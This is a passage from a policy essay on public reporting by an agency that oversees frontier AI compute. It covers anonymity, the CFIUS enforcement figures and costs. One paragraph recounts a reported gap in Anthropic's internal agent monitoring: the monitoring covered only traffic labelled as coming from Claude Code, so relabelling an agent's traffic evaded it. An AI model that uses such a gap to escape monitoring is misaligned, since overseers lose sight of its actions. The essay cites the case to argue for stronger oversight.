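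That consequence works only when the unpublished definition is strict. If officials decided that post-training didn't count, developers would benefit and the agency would lose nothing by staying silent. An independent inspector should therefore be able to publish a summary once the deadline passes. The 60-day deadline and both consequences are inferences from the weaknesses of section 1872, not recommendations from the published work on compute.

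A public list of deadlines would make delays easier to notice. California keeps an online register of the reports that agencies owe its legislature. One entry, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates for the annual summary of AI incidents, beginning with 1 January 2027. The entry also has a column for the filing date, so anyone will be able to see whether a summary is late.

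### With so few developers, a count may identify one

The strongest objection to the model report is that the industry is too small for totals to keep companies anonymous. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. The paper treats this as an advantage because regulation would burden few companies, but having so few also makes them easy to identify.

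In the invented year, the number of filers rose from seven to nine. If competitors know of only two start-ups that have recently raised enough money to train very large models, they can guess that both have filed. They would learn that each start-up had at least planned a run above the threshold, but not the run's size or purpose. Some of this information would no longer be new by July.

The agency could reduce the risk further by counting a developer only from the year its training begins. The published number would then stay at seven, because both newcomers had reported only plans. This would make the figure a less useful measure of the agency's work, but it is better than withholding the number. If only one or two developers filed, the agency would publish "fewer than three".

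CFIUS accepts some risk of this kind. For 2025, it lists eight countries, including Estonia and Jordan, that each had investors in only one deal involving critical technology. Someone who follows such deals could probably guess some of the companies, even though the law makes the filings confidential. An American agency therefore considers small numbers publishable, although publishing them could still cause harm. A guess about who bought a company may also be less damaging than a guess about who is about to train a new model.

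The objection is therefore convincing for compute totals and for counts broken down by size, region or provider, but it is weak for the overall number of filers, because outsiders already know most of the companies that can afford to train at this scale.

### Safe totals may say too little

Even when the agency withholds the compute total and every name except that of the penalised company, anonymous totals can still reveal a change in how it works, as CFIUS's figures show. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 site visits and five civil penalties for 2024. In 2025 CFIUS made only 40 visits, and Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report Key Statistics and Trends* notes that it imposed no monetary penalties, although the number of deals it reviewed rose from 325 to 347.

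Fenwick suggests that the fall may reflect a lighter approach to enforcement. The funding gaps and staff shortages that CFIUS describes could also explain part of it. The totals don't show the cause, but without them few people outside the government would have known to look for one. Members of Congress, who get a fuller version of the report, are better placed to find it.

Totals are much worse at revealing a weakness that nobody thought to count. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring entirely. A published percentage of monitored traffic found harmless could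 have been accurate without revealing this gap.

The model report therefore needs a written account by inspectors as well as figures. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement that a review took place could create "a false sense of security". They want evaluators to describe their access, their findings and any remaining uncertainty. Their proposal concerns reviews of AI companies, but the same requirements would suit an inspector of a monitoring agency. The inspector should also say whether anything the agency withheld would change a reader's conclusions. In the invented year, she could confirm that the missing compute total didn't hide a failure to check the largest developer.

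### The cost of compiling the figures

In the United States, this work would probably fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as struggling with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested 450 million dollars for the bureau for the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap completely. Writing a public report would also take officials' time away from inspections.

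An official could count 31 filings, 12 record requests and 14 new inquiries by hand in a day. Checking whether developers have reported their compute correctly is expensive, but the agency needs to do that, and to decide what counts as a training run, whether or not it publishes the results. The main extra costs of publishing are the disclosure tests, the legal review beforehand and the outside inspector's work.

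Developers would also have to do some of the work. Itemising compute takes more effort than reporting a single total, and companies that rent from several providers would have to combine their records. Most of this effort comes from the duty to report, not from publication.

The agency could save money by designing its case system around the public report from the start. Officials would record each refusal, notice and error when it happened, and the system would produce the totals. Adding a category later is harder, and the agency cannot produce figures for past years if its system never logged the activity, as with the FBI's participants filter.
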